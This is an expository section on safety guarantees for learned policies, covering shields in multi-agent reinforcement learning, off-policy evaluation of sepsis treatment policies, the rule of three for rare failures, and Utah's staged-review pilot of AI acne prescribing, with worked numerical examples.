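### Shields and safety filters

A shield checks actions while the system is running. It either removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses or replaces an unsafe choice afterwards. Like the trading halts described earlier, it works even if the learned policy is badly wrong.

Suppose a fund must hold no more than 10 units of a share when the market closes, and can sell at most 4 units an hour. The designers work backwards from the close and find that the fund can hold at most 14 units with one hour left and 18 with two hours left. The shield therefore blocks a purchase that would take the fund to 19 units two hours before the close, although holding 19 units then would not itself break the rule. More generally, the designers keep a state only if at least one action is certain to lead to a state they also keep.

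This kind of shield needs a complete list of possible next states, but not their exact probabilities. The fund's shield depends on the fund always being able to sell 4 units an hour, which may not be possible in a crash. A shield of this kind also cannot prevent death from sepsis, because no action rules it out, but it could enforce a maximum dose. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes an alternative, probabilistic shields, which use model checking to limit the probability of harm but need the transition probabilities.

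When several agents act together, each agent's shield must also account for what the others do. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the result is unsafe only if both choose 1. The agents could be the fluid and vasopressor programs described earlier, with 1 meaning a higher dose. One central shield could allow the other three combinations. If each agent has its own shield and must be safe whatever the other does, both must always choose 0, and the patient can never receive a higher dose of either drug.

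Adalat and colleagues solve this with contracts. If agent 2 promises always to choose 0, agent 1 may choose 1. Their program keeps a set of promises only if every combination of permitted actions fulfils every promise. The agents then learn which of these contracts gives the highest team reward, and switch contracts only between episodes. In three of the six simulated environments, separate shields that had to allow for any behaviour by teammates could not enforce the chosen safety rule. In one of these, a runner must pass through doors that two teammates hold open, which is safe only if they promise to stay.

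The proof requires a finite safety model and agents that satisfy their contracts. A hospital can impose a contract on its own programs, but a fund cannot impose one on its rivals.

*Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems* (Lederer, Noorani and Krause, 2025) presents a filter for agents that cannot coordinate their actions. The filter uses a learned safety score, which is positive only in safe states. Each agent looks for the action closest to its intended one that keeps the score, adjusted for entropic risk, high enough even if every other agent acts in the worst possible way. If at least one agent finds such an action, the whole team meets the safety condition at that step; otherwise, all agents stay close to a policy already known to be safe.

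The agents need to know the current state of the whole system, a safe policy, a probability distribution over the possible dynamics and a limit on how strongly their actions affect the safety score. A trading fund rarely knows its rivals' positions. If it had to allow for every rival selling everything at once, it might have no safe action left.

The filter guarantees that the probability of failure over K steps is at most K × exp(−βm), where β is risk aversion and m is the safety margin at each step. Keeping that probability below 0.1% over 250 steps requires βm to be about 12.4. Lederer and colleagues set m to zero in their experiments, so the formula gives no useful limit beyond the first step. They also estimated each action's risk from only five samples, which would usually miss a rare disaster. Violations became less frequent as β increased, but this is evidence from small simulations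 with two to four agents, not a proof.

### Certificates lapse when others adapt

Suppose a market can absorb sales of 10 units a day without crashing, and two funds have never sold more than 4 units each in a day. Both retrain their programs, and each obtains a proof that it can safely sell up to 6 units because the other sells at most 4. When both new programs go live, the funds can sell 12 units together and cause a crash. Both proofs are correct, but each assumes that the other fund has not changed.

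Related results exist for language-model agents that can use other software. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents can reach a forbidden goal by combining abilities that are harmless separately.

A certificate can remain valid after a small enough change. The earlier bound for a faulty teammate also applies when other agents retrain, so the added risk is small if their new policies very rarely choose a different action than the old ones would.

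Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, study a case where other agents react to a policy without learning. A self-driving car predicts a pedestrian's path and keeps clear of a zone around it. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets the size of the zone from past prediction errors. If the car starts to drive more aggressively, the pedestrian may walk differently, so the old errors no longer apply. Their method allows for this change:

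1. Start with a policy and a zone that are known to be safe, even if they are very cautious.
2. Run the policy, and measure how far pedestrians stray from their predicted paths.
3. Calculate how much the next policy could change those paths, and enlarge the measured zone by that amount.
4. Update the policy, and return to step 2.

For example, if nearly all pedestrians stay within 1.2 metres of the predicted path and the update can shift them by at most 0.2 metres, a zone of 1.4 metres is safe for the new policy. Measuring the zone takes a lot of data for rare events. To limit the probability of failure to 5% with 95% confidence, the method needs at least 600 runs after each update, and to limit it to 0.1%, it needs at least 1.5 million.

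Another approach is to remeasure the errors after each change until the policy and the reactions to it settle. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, prove that this works if each adjustment causes a smaller one in response. The forced sales in the earlier leverage example die out under the same condition. The guarantee applies only once behaviour has settled, so an accident could happen before then. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that another method controls only the long-run average rate of errors, which could still allow many errors in a crisis.

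These methods assume that other agents react smoothly, but a fund with a stop-loss may sell everything after a tiny further fall in price. They also assume that the way others react stays the same, which may hold for a pedestrian during a test but not for a rival fund that retrains its program.

A limit that applies regardless of what the agents learn avoids the problem. In the example with two funds, an exchange could block each fund from selling more than 5 units a day. Both funds could then retrain as often as they liked without together selling more than 10 units a day. The limit would also stop one fund from selling 8 units on a day when the other sold none, even though the market could have absorbed them.

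## What patient records, market data and live use can establish

An exchange that limits two funds to 5 units a day each relies on an estimate that the market can absorb 10. Such estimates need to be checked against real markets, just as a sepsis model needs to be checked against real patients. Reusing past records puts nobody at risk, but the records show the results of decisions that other people or programs made. Live use shows how the new policy performs, but it exposes patients and investors to the policy's mistakes.

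### Reweighting old records

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform from data that a different policy produced. A common method gives each record an importance weight, as in the rare-event simulations described earlier. The weight compares how likely the new policy π and the doctors' policy b were to choose the recorded treatments:

weight = [π(a₁ | s₁)/b(a₁ | s₁)] × [π(a₂ | s₂)/b(a₂ | s₂)] × …

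Suppose doctors make two decisions for each patient and choose a high dose 20% of the time. A new policy would choose it 60% of the time. The table shows what 1,000 records might contain.

| Doses | Records | Deaths | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High, high | 40 | 4 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| High, low | 160 | 16 | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 |
| Low, high | 160 | 16 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |
| Low, low | 640 | 128 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

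Mortality under the doctors was 16.4%. Multiplying each death by its weight and adding the results gives 36 + 24 + 24 + 32 = 116, so the new policy's estimated mortality is 11.6%.

This estimate depends heavily on the 40 patients who received two high doses. One more death among them would raise it by 0.9 percentage points, 36 times the effect of one more death among the 640. The effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, is 250 here, so the 1,000 records give about as much information as 250 patients treated under the new policy. Each further decision halves that number, so with ten decisions in total the records give about as much information as one patient.

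Evaluating several agents at once is harder than evaluating one, because their ratios multiply too. If ten agents chose independently and all changed their policies this much, one step would shrink the effective sample as much as ten steps do for a single agent. A trading firm would also need to know the probabilities with which its rivals chose their orders.

Estimates of rare harm are affected most. Suppose two high doses cause a fatal reaction in 1 patient in 1,000. About 96% of datasets like this one would contain no such death among the 40 patients who received two high doses, so the estimated risk would be zero. Yet the new policy would give two high doses to 36% of patients instead of 4%. CVaR estimates have the same weakness because they depend on the few worst episodes, and reweighting may leave almost none of them.

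### How few patients remain

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, measured this loss for sepsis. They learned a policy that chose fluids and vasopressors every four hours, then tested it on 3,855 other patients. The policy chose one treatment at each step, so a patient who received a different one at any step had a weight of zero. On average, only 25 patients remained. Only 167 remained even for a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment.

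The 25 patients were also unusual in that they had stayed about 15 hours on average, compared with 52 for all patients. With one common estimator, a policy of never giving either treatment appeared to beat every other policy, including the doctors' own, because the estimator kept only patients whom the doctors had left untreated, and those patients were less ill.

Some of the healthcare studies described earlier don't use weights and instead check whether patients did better when their doses were close to the policy's. Gottesman and colleagues ran a version of this test on a random policy and on a policy that never treated anyone. Both produced much the same pattern as the learned policy, with the lowest mortality where the doses agreed. Almost any policy looked good because sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, and most of the dose categories contained doses far smaller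 than the largest ones.

A model fitted to patient records can evaluate a policy without discarding any patients, but its estimate can be far too optimistic. One such model gave the learned policy a score of about 70, although saving every patient would have scored only about 50 at the usual length of stay.

### The choice of time step

In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) examined how step length affects such results. They used 18,377 intensive-care stays, in which 5.9% of patients died, and kept 15% for testing. To keep the effective sample from becoming too small, they capped the largest weights and let each policy follow the doctors' estimated choices 10% of the time.

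The table gives results for policies learned with one-hour steps and a fixed model of the doctors' behaviour. The researchers selected a policy separately for each row.

| Time step in test data | Effective sample size | Estimated survival (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 48 | 95.8% (93.5–97.9%) |
| 2 hours | 74 | 93.5% (91.1–95.8%) |
| 4 hours | 163 | 94.9% (92.7–96.9%) |
| 8 hours | 341 | 94.1% (92.2–95.7%) |

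The doctors' survival rate of 94.1% lies inside every interval, so none of these rows establishes an improvement. With longer steps, the policy and the doctors have fewer decisions to disagree on, so more records count toward the estimate. But an eight-hour step may merge a fall in blood pressure with the doctor's response to it, which makes cause and effect harder to separate. Overall, Sun and Tang found that policies learned with one-hour and two-hour steps performed best and most consistently.

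Neither choice gives much information about rare harm. At a mortality of 5.9%, an effective sample size of 48 patients corresponds to about three deaths, and one of 341 to about 20. A harm that affects one patient in 1,000 would probably not appear.

### Reasons that the records omit

These methods assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcomes. Gottesman and colleagues point out that no statistical check can confirm this, so researchers have to rely on medical knowledge.

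Unrecorded reasons for doctors' decisions matter most for disasters, because doctors try hard to prevent these. Suppose 1 patient in 1,000 has a fatal allergy to a drug and wears a warning bracelet that the database does not mention. Doctors never give these patients the drug, so even ten million records would contain no deaths from it and would not reveal the danger. A policy that relies on the database might give the drug to everyone and kill 1 patient in 1,000.

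### What offline guarantees promise

Some offline learning algorithms come with a proof about the policy they produce. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*, use pessimism to handle gaps in the data:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities from the records.
2. Subtract a penalty from the value of each treatment in each state. The penalty is largest for a treatment with no records and shrinks as records accumulate.
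3. Work backwards to find the policy with the best penalised value, applying entropic risk at every step.

A proof shows that, with enough data, the learned policy's risk-adjusted value is very likely to be within a chosen distance of the best achievable value. This does not limit the probability of death, because if every available policy is dangerous, the learned one will be too. The proof also assumes finitely many states, records that cover what the best policy would do, and independent samples, but hourly readings from one patient are not independent.

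The penalty can be extremely conservative. One example is a problem the size of the sepsis model described earlier, with a discount factor of 0.99, a million records and a 5% error allowance in the penalty formula. With almost no risk aversion, a treatment needs about 1,400 records in the same state before its penalty falls below that of an untried treatment. With β = 0.1, it needs about 850,000. Bahrami and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the amount of data required must grow exponentially.

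*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) addresses harm to individuals more directly. It counts a treatment as harmful if the patient does worse than they would have under a reference treatment. In its example, four patients each receive surgery or medication at two stages. Surgery at both stages gives the highest total outcome, 30, but harms patients in half of the decisions. Using medication at the second stage instead lowers the total to 29 and halves the harm rate.

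Nobody can observe the same patient under both treatments, so the harm rate, the share of patients a treatment leaves worse off, depends on an assumed correlation between the two outcomes. Suppose a treatment raises a health score by 1 on average, and scores under either option are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The formula that Li and colleagues use gives a harm rate of 36% if the outcomes are uncorrelated and 13% if their correlation is 0.9. Patient records fit both correlations equally well, so Li and colleagues recommend trying a range.

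Their algorithm subtracts a multiple of the estimated harm rate from the reward. They prove an upper bound on how much more harm the learned policy can cause than the best policy for that penalised objective. The bound covers only this excess, so total harm can still be high if the best policy is harmful. It also assumes that there are no hidden reasons for treatment, that the data have good coverage, and that the best two actions are nearly tied in only a few states.

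On records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, the method reduced the estimated harm rate from 26.8% to between 6.5% and 13.0%, depending on the penalty and the assumed correlation. These estimates use importance weights and count a slightly worse result the same as a disastrous one. The paper also describes a version that accounts for the size of the harm.

### The rule of three

Live use needs no reweighting, because the new policy makes the decisions. Suppose it has handled n independent cases without a failure. If the true probability of failure is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

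(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the 3/n limit comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. With no failures, the upper limit on the failure probability is about 3% after 100 cases, 0.6% after 500 and 1 in 10,000 after 30,000. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so it would then take about 47,000 cases to bring the limit down to 1 in 10,000.

No formula can give a smaller upper limit on the risk from the same clean record without further assumptions. If the true risk were 0.5%, 8% of 500-case records would be clean. A formula that gave an upper limit of 0.4% for every clean record would therefore be wrong more often than the allowed 5%.

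### The Utah prescribing pilot

In October 2026, Utah let an AI from the company Nolla Health write initial acne prescriptions, with three stages of physician review, as Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) gives the details:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews each prescription before it goes out.
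2. For the next 400, the AI sends prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews them weekly.
3. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

If the reviewers find no dangerous prescriptions, the AI's rate of dangerous prescriptions could still be as high as 3% after the first stage and 0.6% after the second. The limit on harm to patients is weaker, because a doctor could have stopped a bad prescription in the first stage. Only the 400 patients in the second stage are treated without a prior check, and if none of them is harmed, the rate of harm could still be as high as 0.75%.

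The third stage gathers evidence slowly. If physicians check only 10% of prescriptions, Nolla would need about 300,000 patients, with one prescription each, to get the 30,000 clean reviews needed for a limit of 1 in 10,000. Any update to the AI also weakens the evidence, since the earlier cases came from a different version.

The pilot is safer but less informative because its treatments are mild. It covers eight creams and gels whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Suppose the AI made a serious mistake in 5% of cases, and only 1 in 10,000 of those mistakes caused serious harm. There would be a 99.75% chance that none of 500 patients would be seriously harmed. If the same AI prescribed drugs for which one mistake in ten caused serious harm, 1 patient in 200 would be harmed this way. A pilot without serious injuries would therefore provide almost no evidence that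 the AI is fit to prescribe stronger drugs. Physicians' reviews are more useful because they can reveal mistakes that caused no harm.

A clean record would also apply only to patients like those in the pilot. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that the pilot accepts adults with mild to moderate acne and excludes pregnant patients and those with weakened immune systems. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser hopes to include patients as young as 13 and says the company tested more than 10,000 cases before the pilot. Such tests can show whether the AI makes sensible recommendations, but not what happens to patients who follow them.

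Utah's earlier pilot of AI prescription renewals involves riskier drugs. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that it covers 190 medications and that doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class. Finding no errors in those 250 limits the error rate for the class to 1.2%, but a particular drug in the class might have appeared only a few times.

### Twelve years of trading

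If days were independent and conditions never changed, a fund that had traded for 3,000 days, about 12 years, without ruin could put an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on its daily chance of ruin. Showing that the yearly chance is at most 1%, which requires the much lower daily chance calculated earlier, would take about 300 years without ruin.

Trading days are not independent, because large losses cluster in crises. Twelve calm years may provide almost no evidence about how the fund behaves in a crisis. Adding the records of other funds helps little if the same crises hit them all, as in the earlier example of a fitted tail.

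Conditions also change when other traders adapt. In the simulation described earlier, crashes became far more common when the number of AI agents rose by half, so an absence of crashes with the smaller group would not reliably predict how the larger one would behave. Testing a policy on old prices has a similar flaw, because it usually assumes that the policy's orders would not have changed other traders' behavior.

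### Why an unseen tail needs an assumption

The rule of three limits how often a catastrophe happens, but not how large it is. Data alone cannot limit the size. Imagine two funds whose losses are never negative:

- Fund F never loses more than 100 in an episode.
- Fund G is identical, except that it loses K in 1 episode in 10 million.

G has a 99.9% chance of never losing K over 10,000 independent episodes, in which case its record looks exactly like one from F. But if K is 1 trillion, G's mean loss is at least 100,000 and its CVaR at 0.1% is at least 100 million.

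The same construction defeats any formula that claims to turn 10,000 observed losses into an upper limit on CVaR at 0.1%:

1. Find a number U that is higher than the formula's answer for at least 99% of records from F.
2. Choose K above 10,000 × U. G's CVaR at 0.1% is then greater than U.
3. Records from G match records from F with probability 99.9%, so the formula's answer for G is below U at least 98.9% of the time. It is wrong in all those cases.

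Extreme-value extrapolation avoids this result by assuming a shape for the tail, and a simulator-based certificate avoids it by assuming that the simulator is right. Designers can sometimes enforce a cap on the loss, which is a more reliable assumption. If no loss can exceed M, and none of n independent episodes lost more than 100, the mean loss is at most 100 + 3M/n with 95% confidence. If M is 10,000 and n is 30,000, the unseen tail adds at most 1 to this bound.

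A fund that buys shares only with its own money cannot lose more than it invested, but a fund that sells borrowed shares to bet on falling prices has no such cap on its losses. Utah's list of eight creams and gels works somewhat like a cap, since it limits the harm a wrong prescription can do, however often the AI makes mistakes.

### What regulators ask for

Utah's conditions focus on monitoring. According to Cybernews, Nolla must report adverse events within 24 hours and must also report how often the AI's decisions agree with those of the reviewing physicians. The company also sends the state monthly reports on patient numbers and observed outcomes, according to KSL. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state's wider programme also uses outside evaluators. These accounts mention no maximum rate of harm. The Utah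 Department of Commerce says its agreements with companies do not endorse or approve their technology.

In January 2026 it was unclear whether federal rules on medical devices would apply to prescribing software. Becker's Hospital Review reported that the Food and Drug Administration had taken no position on the renewal pilot and had said the issue was outside its remit. A former chief counsel of the agency thought it might defer to the states or eventually require authorisation. For products that count as devices, American law requires a reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, which is judged from the evidence without a numerical limit on rare harm.

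Bank regulators have also relied on review and monitoring. In their original guidance on model risk, issued in 2011, American regulators asked banks to examine the reasoning behind a model, monitor it in use and compare its forecasts with outcomes. The Basel check described earlier does set a numerical threshold, but for losses that should occur on about 2.5 days a year. A loss with a daily probability of 1 in 10,000 would occur about once in 40 years, so counting such losses would take decades to show whether a bank had estimated their probability correctly.
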